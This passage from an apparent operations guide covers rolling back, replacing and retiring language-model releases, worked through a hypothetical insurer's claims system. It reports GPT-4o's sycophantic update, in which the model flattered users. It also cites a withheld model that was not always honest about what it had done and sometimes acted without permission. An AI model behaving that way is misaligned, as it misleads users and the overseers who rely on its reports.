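| Model | The exact version, not a name that always points to the newest one | The provider changes the model behind the name |
| Prompts | The full text, including descriptions of any tools | The old model gets instructions that someone wrote for the new one |
| Settings | Every value, including those left at the provider's default | A default changes and nobody notices |
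| Search index | A copy, and the model that built it | Searches return the wrong documents |
| Filters and thresholds | The rules, and the scores at which they apply | The same score leads to a different decision |
| Surrounding code | The version of the code and of the libraries it uses | The software passes the model the wrong history |
| Data formats | The fields the release reads and writes | The old release misreads newer records |
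| Results | The error rate for each type of claim, and the dates in use | Nobody can tell whether the rollback worked |

The best way to test the record is to rebuild the release from it on a spare machine, run 200 old claims through the rebuilt release, and compare the results with the original decisions. Language models can give slightly different answers each time, so the insurer should also run the same claims through the current release twice to learn how many differences are normal. If the rebuilt release differs from the original decisions much more often than that, it is missing some part of the old release.

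### The steps of a rollback

Suppose the insurer changes its prompt on a Monday, and for three days the new release gets 3% of its decisions wrong instead of the usual 1%. The rollback has six steps:

1. Freeze all other changes, so that nobody introduces a second fault or hides the first.
2. Choose the last release known to be good.
3. Check that it can still read the current data and work with the current index and software.
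4. Send it a small share of the claims.
5. Widen the share.
6. Verify that the old behaviour has returned.

The last good release may not be the one just before the update. At the end of March, an engineer investigating Claude Code's forgetfulness could have rolled back to the 25 March version, which didn't have that bug but already had the lower effort setting. The insurer should choose a release by its recorded error rates, not by date alone.

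If the restored release handles only 10% of the claims for a day in step 4, the bad one handles the rest, making another 4,320 decisions and about 86 more errors than usual. The insurer can avoid most of these extra errors by first testing the restored release on old claims, which takes minutes of computing time. Its auditors re-check 400 decisions a day, so after three days they have 1,200 claims with known right answers. The bad release got about 36 of these wrong, and the restored one should get about 12 wrong.

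After that, running the earlier release on 10% of claims for an hour, or about 20 claims, is enough to catch crude technical failures such as blank scores. The insurer can then raise the share to half and, an hour later, to all claims. A release with months of good results needs less proof than a new one. If the errors could ruin people, the fallback should handle the remaining claims until the earlier release takes them all.

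To verify the rollback, the insurer checks that every server is running the old release and that the provider's records show calls only to the old model. The next day's audit should find about four errors in 400, and the fraud team's referrals should return to about 120 a day. One day of good results is reassuring but cannot rule out a second fault that affects few claims.

Engineers may prefer to "fix forward", meaning to repair the new release and leave it in place. This makes sense when the cause is clear and the repair is small. Anthropic fixed the history bug this way, but it took the company more than a week to discover and confirm its cause, whereas a rollback doesn't require anyone to understand the fault first.

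### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the mistake.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

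OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the test and trial results and released the model.

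The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard here. It measured whether people were pleased, and an overly agreeable model tends to do well on that measure, so the trial rewarded the fault it needed to catch. The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged a release by claimants' satisfaction, because a system that paid every claim would get excellent ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that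 paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

OpenAI seems to have been right to change the prompt first and then roll back the model. A prompt change is fast but uncertain, since the underlying model keeps its tendencies, and it gave some relief while the slower, more reliable rollback got under way. Most of the delay came before either step, as the update was fully in place for about two days before OpenAI decided it had to act. A faster rollback would therefore have helped less than a test for sycophancy before launch.

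### Gradual release or two full copies

An organisation can introduce updates in ways that make them easier to roll back. In a gradual release, the new version gets a small share of the work, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. The alternative, often called a blue-green deployment, is to keep full copies of the old and new versions running, with a switch that sends all the work to one or the other.

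| | Gradual release | Two full copies |
|---|---|---|
| Who meets a fault first | A small share of customers | Every customer |
| Time to go back | Minutes, if the old version still has enough capacity | Seconds |
| Running cost | Slightly more than one system | Up to twice as much |
| Main weakness | A small share may contain too few cases to reveal the fault | Both copies may share a database that the new one has changed |

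If the insurer had given its bad release 5% of the claims on Monday, the release would have made about seven errors in 240 decisions, five more than usual. At full scale, it made 96 more than usual that day. But auditors would need to check all 240 decisions, which takes 48 hours of work. With an alarm at six errors, they would catch a 3% error rate on about 73% of days and get a false alarm on about 3.5%. A fault that affects only caravans could easily go unnoticed, because a day's share might include just one or two caravan claims.

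The insurer can combine the two methods by keeping a complete copy of the old release running while the new one takes a growing share of the claims. Because the insurer rents its model from a provider and pays for each use, the idle copy costs little beyond storage for its prompts and index. A company that runs a large model on its own machines would have to buy or rent a second set of machines, so it might accept a slower rollback instead.

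### What blocks a rollback

If the data format has changed between releases, the old release may misread records that the new one wrote. For example, if an insurer's new release rates damage from 0 to 100 and the old one used 0 to 10, the old release will treat a scratched bumper rated 8 as nearly a write-off. The new release can write both ratings until the insurer is sure that it will not go back. NIST lists a lack of backward compatibility among the warning signs in a supplier's software.

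**A search index from another embedding model.** The claims system looks up policy documents by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software compares the list for a claim, q, with the list for each document, d, often using the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A result near 1 means the texts are similar, but only if the same embedding model produced both lists. In a simplified example, the old model represents windscreens as (1, 0) and floods as (0, 1), and the new model does the reverse. If the old release searches the new index for a windscreen claim, it finds the flood policies, with a perfect score of 1. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the search usually fails with an error, which is better because somebody notices.

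Rebuilding an index of two million documents at 100 a second takes about five and a half hours, so the insurer should keep the old index for several weeks after an update and continue adding new policies to it. Without those additions, the restored release would cover only policies from before the update.

Some systems save notes about customers for later conversations, and these notes can remain after a rollback. If an insurer's bad release wrote "cracked windscreens not covered" in a customer's file, the restored release may read the note and refuse the next claim as well. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's saved memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Each note should record which release wrote it, so that the insurer can set aside all notes from the bad one.

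Rolling back may reopen a **known security flaw** that the new release fixed and that attackers have since read about. The insurer can add the fix to the old release, but nobody has run that combination before, so it needs its own tests. If the flaw lets a line hidden in an invoice change who gets paid, staying on the fallback is safer.

The insurer cannot roll back to a model that its provider has withdrawn, however good it was. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports complaints from users who think the replacement is worse.

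### Knight Capital

One of the clearest warnings about incompatible rollbacks comes from non-AI trading software at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what went wrong.

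The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

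The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag triggered Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Orders were still arriving with the flag, which now made the old code on those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC order does not separate the losses before the removal from those after it.

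The staff restored the old code but not the old meaning of the flag, and the release was safe only if the two matched. Disconnecting the router first would have given them time to notice the mismatch. The SEC found that Knight had not given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had also installed the new code in stages, a few servers a day from 27 July. This probably gave no protection, because the trading programme had not opened and no flagged orders would have reached the code. A gradual release is informative only if the new version does the real work it is meant for. Knight did have a warning on the day. Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

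According to NYU's database entry *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the company paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying the findings.

### The decisions that remain

The insurer can switch back to its old release in minutes, but by then the bad release has made 14,400 decisions over three days. At a 3% error rate, about 432 of them are wrong, 288 more than usual. Some customers have had valid claims refused, and the restored release will not reprocess those claims unless someone resubmits them.

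Re-checking every decision at 12 minutes each would take 2,880 hours. The 40 assessors could finish in 12 working days if they did nothing else, or in 36 if they each worked two extra hours a day on top of their ordinary claims.

A random sample takes much less work, and the auditors already have one. From 36 errors in 1,200 decisions, the insurer can estimate that the bad release made between about 290 and 570 errors in total (a 95% confidence interval). This estimate helps the insurer decide how much effort to put into the repair, but the sample does little for the affected customers because it identifies only 36 of them.

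A targeted review finds far more errors. If the audit shows that the extra errors are all in windscreen claims, the insurer can re-check all 720 windscreen decisions from those three days. This takes 144 hours, a twentieth of the time needed for a full review, and finds about 295 of the 432 errors, including all 288 extra ones. Assessors should start with the refusals, because wrongful refusals usually do more harm than overpayments.

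The insurer may have misunderstood the fault. It can test this by checking a random sample of 300 other decisions, which takes 60 hours. If about three are wrong, the rest of the system was probably working normally, but if nine are wrong, the review is too narrow.

The insurer can also run all 14,400 claims through the restored release and have assessors look only at those where the two releases disagree. The insurer can do this without a theory about the cause. It will miss claims that both releases get wrong, and in some disagreements the newer release will be right. It would still be a sensible first pass for most organisations, because computing time costs much less than assessors' time.

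The insurer needs to correct the scores as well as the decisions. The fraud team's software has used three days of bad scores, and the finance department will use them at the end of the month. Once the restored release has rescored the claims, the insurer should send the new scores to both teams and rerun the fraud checks. It may be too late to recover money already paid to a fraudster.

### Undoing what an agent has done

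A faulty agent leaves behind actions as well as decisions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the changes it has made in the outside world. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point, but whether it can reverse a change in the outside world depends on the action, as the insurer's repair agent shows.

| Action | Type | What the insurer can do |
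|---|---|---|
| Reads the customer's policy | Changes nothing | Nothing is needed |
| Books a garage | Reversible | Cancel the booking |
| Orders the glass | Compensable | Return it and pay a fee |
| Tells the customer that the repair is free | Irreversible | Send a correction, which the customer may not accept |

Formally, an action a is reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ such that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. Compensating for an action only brings the world to an acceptable state, with some loss.

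In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long task made of steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the software compensates for the earlier ones in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply such ideas to AI agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the task, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has happened. Its own method works out how to reverse a proposed action before it runs, and blocks the action if it is not reversible enough.

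Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every software service offer an "undo" call and report its limits, such as how long an action can be undone. When a task uses several services, the earliest deadline applies to the whole task. If the garage accepts cancellations for 24 hours and the glass supplier accepts returns for a week, the insurer has 24 hours to undo the whole repair.

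Restoring old data can also do damage. If an agent overwrites a customer's address and the customer then corrects it, restoring the saved address replaces the correct address with an old one.

The insurer also needs to know in advance how it can reverse each tool's actions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared format for declaring this across different kinds of tools. According to the paper, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool carry a label such as "read-only" or "destructive" but has no direct way to state how to reverse an action, who may do so or for how long.

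*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. This is useful inside a sandbox, where the software controls everything the agent can touch, but it cannot reverse a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as their rarest capability, and undoing outside effects such as payments as even rarer. For now, the insurer would do better to require approval for irreversible actions than to rely on rollback.

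### Finding the cause and returning to service

A rollback removes the pressure to find out what went wrong, and the investigation can easily lapse once work resumes. NIST's advice to look for the root cause also covers the organisation's own processes, and an earlier failure at Knight shows why that matters. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend recovery exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's operation and added a check of the test data to a list. According to the SEC, Knight did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and it designed its changes to prevent only the exact problem from recurring.

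For the insurer, the immediate cause might be a new line in the prompt that tells the model to refuse claims for "existing damage", which the model takes to include any cracked windscreen. Deleting the line would fix the fault, but reviewers should also find out why the tests included no cracked windscreens, why the bad release ran for three days, and whether the same line appears in the prompts for other kinds of insurance.

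Anthropic found its faulty instruction by ablation, removing lines from a prompt and measuring the effect of each removal. An insurer can do this with just a few hundred old claims. Anthropic also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. For changes that might make the model less capable, it added gradual releases and "soak periods", during which a change runs for a while before the company releases it more widely.

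Before the corrected release returns, the insurer could require that:

- engineers can make the fault appear by restoring its cause and disappear by removing it
- the release correctly decides the windscreen claims that its predecessor got wrong
- it shows no sign of the fault in 300 new windscreen claims
- its error rate is no higher than the old release's for any other type of claim
- the old release, with its index and data formats, is ready in case the new one fails again
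- someone who is not responsible for the claims queue has approved the return.

The new claims are needed because engineers will have adjusted the prompt until it handled the old ones. If the fault still affected 1% of windscreen claims, a check of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding no affected claims. The insurer receives 300 windscreen claims in little more than a day, and checking them takes 60 hours. The release should then start with a small share of real claims, like any other update.

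Such conditions are useful only if the organisation is willing to hold back a release that fails them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI held back this release, as it had failed to do in April 2025, but one cancelled launch does not establish that the process is reliable.

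A reviewer should ask for the record of the last good release and the date someone last rebuilt the system from it. The insurer should also be able to list every decision a given release made, because it cannot review them otherwise. For any past rollback, the reviewer should check that the insurer wrote the conditions for return before it made the repair.

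## Moving to a replacement, including when the provider retires the model

The insurer can roll back only while the old release still exists, and providers often withdraw a language model within two years of launching it. The insurer may also want to switch to a better system. Either way, it has to move 4,800 claims a day from a system with a known record to one with none.

### Running both systems at once

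A planned replacement has six steps:

1. Write the acceptance criteria.
2. Run both systems on the same claims, acting only on the old one's answers.
3. Have assessors examine the disagreements.
4. Move claims to the new system in stages.
5. Keep the old system ready to take them back.
6. Switch the old system off on a date fixed in advance.

The insurer sets the criteria before testing so that nobody can loosen them to fit the results. It might require that the new system make no more errors in total than the old one, and not noticeably more on any type of claim. It could also feed the new scores to a copy of the fraud software and require between 100 and 140 referrals a day, close to the usual 120.

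Engineers call the second step shadow running. The new system receives live claims, but the insurer only stores its answers. If the new system can write to the shared table of scores, the fraud software may find two scores for the same claim. Meanwhile, the insurer pays for both models and needs a legal basis for sending customers' data to a second provider. Shadow running works less well for agents. A shadow copy of the repair agent must not book a real garage, so it never gets the garage's reply, and its later steps go untested unless someone simulates the garage.

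The staged move works like the gradual release of an update. It makes sense to begin with claims where mistakes are easy to correct, such as small payments that an assessor can top up. The end date matters because an old system kept "just in case" tends to stay in place for years, along with its fees and passwords, while the people who understand it leave.

### Negative flips

Suppose the shadow run finds that the old system is right on 99.0% of claims and the new one on 99.2%. Total errors fall from 48 to about 38 a day. But the new system fixes 0.7% of claims and breaks 0.5%:

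| Claims per day | New system right | New system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 4,728 | 24 |
| Old system wrong | 34 | 14 |

The 24 claims that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as their share of all cases:

NFR = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all cases)

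The insurer's negative flip rate is 24 ÷ 4,800, or 0.5%. Other researchers use different denominators, so a vendor's rate means little without its definition. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases the old model got right. That barely changes the insurer's figure, but it would double the rate for an old model that was right only half the time. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses "negative flip impact", the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. For the insurer, this is 24 ÷ 38.4, or 62.5%.

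If the flips are scattered at random, the insurer should probably switch, because 38 errors are better than 48. Most claimants file one claim and will never know that the old system would have paid it.

Flips do more harm when people or programs have adapted to the old system. A broker who sends in the same kind of claim every week knows which ones go through, and the fraud team has tuned its software to the old scores. Flips also do more harm when they are concentrated in one group. The insurer's system decides about 30 caravan claims a day. If 12 of the 24 flips are caravan claims, the new system gets at least 40% of those claims wrong, and the overall improvement hides this.

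### Examining the disagreements

During the shadow run, the insurer can see where the two systems differ but not which one is right. If every decision is either to pay or to refuse, the systems differ on about 58 claims a day (the 34 that the replacement fixes and the 24 that it breaks). Checking these takes about 11.5 hours a day, so it needs two assessors. They should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which system gave which.

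Checking disagreements takes much less work than auditing each system separately. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the new system is better, the insurer needs about five days of disagreements, which take 58 hours to check. With separate random samples, it would need about 35,000 claims from each system, or 14,000 hours of work. But this check cannot find the 14 claims a day that both systems get wrong, so the ordinary audit has to continue.

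Some disagreements are just normal variation in a model's answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured this by asking two pairs of small open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points, but 11.0% of questions got reliably better answers and 10.3% got reliably worse ones. Performance improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, performance in law declined, although for that pair the number of questions that deteriorated was within what chance could produce.

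Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single run of each model. The single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes they flagged were noise. Three runs per question were enough for fairly reliable results. The insurer could therefore run each disputed claim three times through both systems before an assessor looks at it. It should keep the claims whose results vary between runs, because the live system decides each claim only once, and a claim it gets right two times out of three is still a problem.

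### Research on preventing flips

An update can cause negative flips even if it doesn't lower overall accuracy. Yan and colleagues at Amazon compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of images, yet they disagreed on 10.4%, so replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing a classifier with a much better one produced a negative flip rate of 3%.

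Their remedy, focal distillation, trains the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging many models cut the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but took about 15 times as many parameters. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found the same kind of flips in models that classify text.

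*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple, 2024) adapted the idea to language models. Companies often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task, and have to retrain it when the underlying model changes. MUSCLE adds a further round of training. Wherever the adapter predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns from the new model, and elsewhere it learns from the old one.

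On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 left accuracy at about 73% but caused negative flips on 10.3% of questions. MUSCLE cut those to 6.1%, a fall of about 40%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of the fall comes from having fewer errors overall. As a share of the new model's errors, negative flips fell from 38% to 30%, a smaller but still useful improvement. The method helped most when the two versions were about equally good. In the move from Phi 1.5 to the clearly better Phi 2, MUSCLE slightly increased negative flips on the same test.

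All this needs access to the model's weights, which the insurer doesn't have because it rents its model. It could instead try to predict which claims will flip and send only those to the old system. Sheng and Lu tested this idea on six updates of open models, using measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old one's. No measure worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they describe, the better measure caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. Only one case had a clear net gain in accuracy, because the old model also got some answers wrong that the new one had right.

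These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But this research gives a deployer no reason to skip the comparison on its own claims. A scheme that sends risky cases to the old model also stops working when the provider withdraws that model.

### When the provider sets the date

A deployer that rents a model can lose control of the schedule in two ways. The provider can retire the model, so that requests fail, or it can change the model behind a name that the deployer's software uses. A dated or "pinned" version protects against the second but not the first. The federal agencies ordered to remove Claude had six months, while an ordinary retirement can come with much less notice. The main terms, from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google Cloud and Microsoft, are:

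| Provider | Notice | What else to know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten it; some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after the shutdown |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages set their own dates |
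| Google Cloud | Google announces the date once the next stable version is out | It blocks new access one month before retirement |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days to try a new generally available model before upgrades begin | Existing customers keep a deprecated model until it retires, after which requests return errors |

Microsoft's terms are from documentation written when GPT-4o was new, so a customer should check the current text.

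Actual notice has varied. Anthropic gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it announced in 2026. OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut them down for developers on 14 January 2027. Both look like generally available models, which should get six months' notice, and OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum about a shutdown "without required notice".

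The date also depends on where the customer gets the model. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4.1. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of Copilot, its programming assistant, 25 days' notice before it dropped the model on 1 June. According to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a service that tracks such notices, Microsoft scheduled the model's retirement on Azure for 14 October, the same day OpenAI first announced a shutdown date for its own developers. Companies that resell models can give even less notice. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* sets the first notice at 14 days before retirement.

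Automatic changes are harder to notice than a shutdown. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes "auto-updated aliases", names that point to whichever version Google currently assigns. Intertwinesys reports that Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, 22 days before retirement. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that Google's notice of 1 December 2026 announced retirements, with automatic routing for some models, and adds that existing software may keep working.

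For the insurer, an alias that switches to a new model could be worse than a pinned model that retires. Requests to the retired model return errors, so the fallback takes over. After an alias change, the claims system keeps running normally, but with new negative flips that nobody has examined. NIST recommends monitoring pre-trained models from other companies continually and independently. The insurer could do this by running the same 200 old claims every night and alerting an engineer when the answers change.

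### Why providers retire models, and who objects

Anthropic says it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites reliability, a simpler choice for developers and, for some models, declining use. Old models also cost money, because a provider has to keep machines ready for them and maintain their safeguards against new attacks. These are good reasons to retire models eventually, but none explains why a customer should have only 60 days.

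Developers mainly object that the recommended replacement behaves differently. Titles of forum posts from 2026 include a plea to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a genuine behavioral replacement" and a report that a newer voice model was worse in languages other than English. People with no complaint rarely post there, so the posts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT in 2025 after some paying users said they needed more time to move.

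The provider's recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire GPT-5. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. An insurer that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to start again. It would usually do better to finish the move it had tested, unless that model was also about to be retired.

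When a provider retires a model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and says it hopes to make past models available again at some point. In October, someone on OpenAI's forum asked whether anyone had kept old outputs from a version of GPT-3.5. Sheng and Lu avoided closed models because those models do not expose the internal data the study needed. Open weights also let other researchers repeat the work years later.

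### Sixty days in practice

Suppose the insurer's system runs on Claude Opus 4.5. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027 and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 instead. A workable plan would look like this:

| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| 23–29 November | Find every use of the model, confirm the candidate and write the acceptance criteria |
| 30 November–13 December | Adapt the prompts and test them on old claims |
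| 14–27 December | Run both systems on live claims |
| 28 December–10 January | Move the claims in stages |
| 11–22 January | Use only the new model, with the old one ready to take over |

The plan has no slack, so if adapting the prompts takes two weeks longer than expected, there will be no return path. The shadow run also falls over Christmas, when the mix of claims may be unusual. Small differences between models can cause problems too. For example, newer Claude models accept only the default temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, so software that sets it to zero for consistency will get errors.

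If the new model goes wrong after 22 January, the insurer has to use its rules, its assessors or a second provider.

With only 14 days' notice, the insurer would lose the model before its shadow run had begun, so it has to start preparing a replacement before the notice arrives. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a "not sooner than" retirement date for each active model, usually a year after launch. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each lasted 14 to 16 months, so the insurer should plan for a replacement roughly once a year. It could keep a set of claims with known answers and try each promising new model on them, so it always has a tested candidate.

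The insurer should keep those test claims on its own computers. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, which developers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them too.

### What to put in the contract

The standard terms suit the provider, and a customer of any size should at least ask for better ones:

- **Notice:** six months in writing, to a named role and not just to whoever opened the account. The same period should apply to resellers.
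- **No silent substitution:** the provider keeps the model behind a pinned name unchanged and does not upgrade it automatically.
- **Overlap:** the old and new models are both available for at least 60 days.
- **Export:** the customer can take its prompts, test cases, logs and training data in a format that other software can read.
- **Exit assistance:** the provider answers technical questions during the move, at an agreed price.
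- **Continued access:** the customer can buy capacity on the old model for a fixed time after general retirement.

OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned models along with the base model, so a customer can realistically export only the training data. A small insurer may get none of these terms from a large provider. If so, it can choose the supplier that gives the longest notice of retirement, or run an open model on its own machines, where no provider can retire it.

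European law gives financial firms a stronger position. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It covers technology services they buy from others, and its strictest contract rules apply where a service supports a "critical or important" function. Those rules would almost certainly apply to a European insurer whose rented model decided 80% of claims.

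Article 28 would require that insurer to document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must let the insurer leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or lowering the quality of service to customers. The insurer must also identify alternatives and work out how to move its data and the service to them. For the claims system, this means showing a supervisor that a second model has passed the acceptance criteria and that the fallback can handle the claims in the meantime.

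Under Article 30, the contract must set out termination rights and minimum notice periods, and ensure that the insurer gets its data back in an accessible format if the contract ends or the provider fails. For critical functions, it must also include a transition period in which the provider keeps supplying the service while the insurer moves elsewhere. The law requires only that this period be "adequate". The insurer's own plan takes 60 days when nothing goes wrong, so six months would be a sensible period to ask for.

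DORA is a good guide for exit terms, but it concentrates on the end of a relationship with a supplier. When a provider retires one model and offers another, the contract usually continues, so the transition period may never start. The insurer should write the contract so that retiring a model also starts the transition period.

### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer should ask for the acceptance criteria, dated before the shadow run began, and for the four-way count of claims that each system got right and wrong, broken down by type of claim. The two accuracy figures alone are not enough, because they would be 99.0% and 99.2% whether there were no negative flips or 24 a day. Each cluster of negative flips should have a decision to fix it, keep those claims on another route or accept it, along with the name of whoever made that decision.

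For each rented model, including those bought through a reseller, the insurer should have a dated plan that gives the earliest possible retirement date, the notice period, the replacement it has tested and the last day it can switch back to the old model. The reviewer should also find out who reads the notices. VentureBeat reported that developers reacted angrily in June 2025 to an email about the end of GPT-4.5 Preview, but the email was a reminder of a date OpenAI had announced in April.

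## Telling the people who rely on the system

When a provider retires a model, it notifies the insurer, but the insurer has to tell everyone who depends on its claims system. The communication plan in NIST's Generative AI Profile has no dates and groups everyone as "AI stakeholders". The insurer needs different messages for at least five groups.

### Who needs to know what

Assessors, the fraud team and the finance department need working instructions, including the hour when scores will stop, which claims will come to them and what to tell customers who phone. Brokers and policyholders who file claims through the insurer's website need to know what will change there, how long decisions will take and what they should save.

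The people the system makes decisions about are easier to miss. If a policyholder hits a parked car, the car's owner may also file a claim, even without a policy or an account with the insurer. An email to account holders won't reach that person, who may not know that software was deciding the claim. The insurer should therefore build its mailing list from the claims.

Other organisations need technical detail and time to test. The car-hire firm and the repair shops may have software that reads the insurer's decisions, so they need the closing date and a sample of the data that will replace the old feed. Regulators need a dated account of what happened and how many people it affected. NIST suggests reporting incidents to regulators "where applicable", so the insurer should look up its reporting duties before an emergency.

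A notice also has to name each product it covers. The day after OpenAI removed several models from ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, whether the same models were about to be retired from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Patel needed to switch models before a live system went down.

### Two timetables

For a planned retirement, 90 days is a reasonable period for a claims system:

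| When | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before | Staff, the car-hire firm, repair shops and the regulator | The reason, the closing date and the replacement |
| 60 days before | Brokers and policyholders | What will change, what to save and whom to ask |
| 30 days before | Anyone with an open claim or appeal | Who will decide it, and whether any deadline moves |
| 7 days before | Anyone still using the old system | The hour at which access ends, and a workaround if they are not ready |
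| Closing day | Everyone | Where to go now, and a contact |
| For 90 days after | Anyone who still writes to the old address | A reply from a person |

In an emergency, the people who have to act come first:

| Time after the stop | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Assessors, the fraud team and finance | The system is off, the fallback is on, and recent scores may be wrong |
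| 1 hour | The car-hire firm, repair shops and brokers | The workaround, and when to expect the next update |
| Same day | Claimants who are waiting | The delay, and a number to call if the need is urgent |
| 3 days, or sooner if the law requires | The regulator | The known facts and the number of people affected |
| 1 week | Customers the faulty release refused | How to get a review |

The one-hour message should leave out the cause unless the insurer is sure of it, because a wrong explanation will be hard to correct later. The program that writes the insurer's customer letters stops when the scores stop, so it can't send letters explaining the stoppage. Someone should write those letters in advance and store them where staff can send them without that program.

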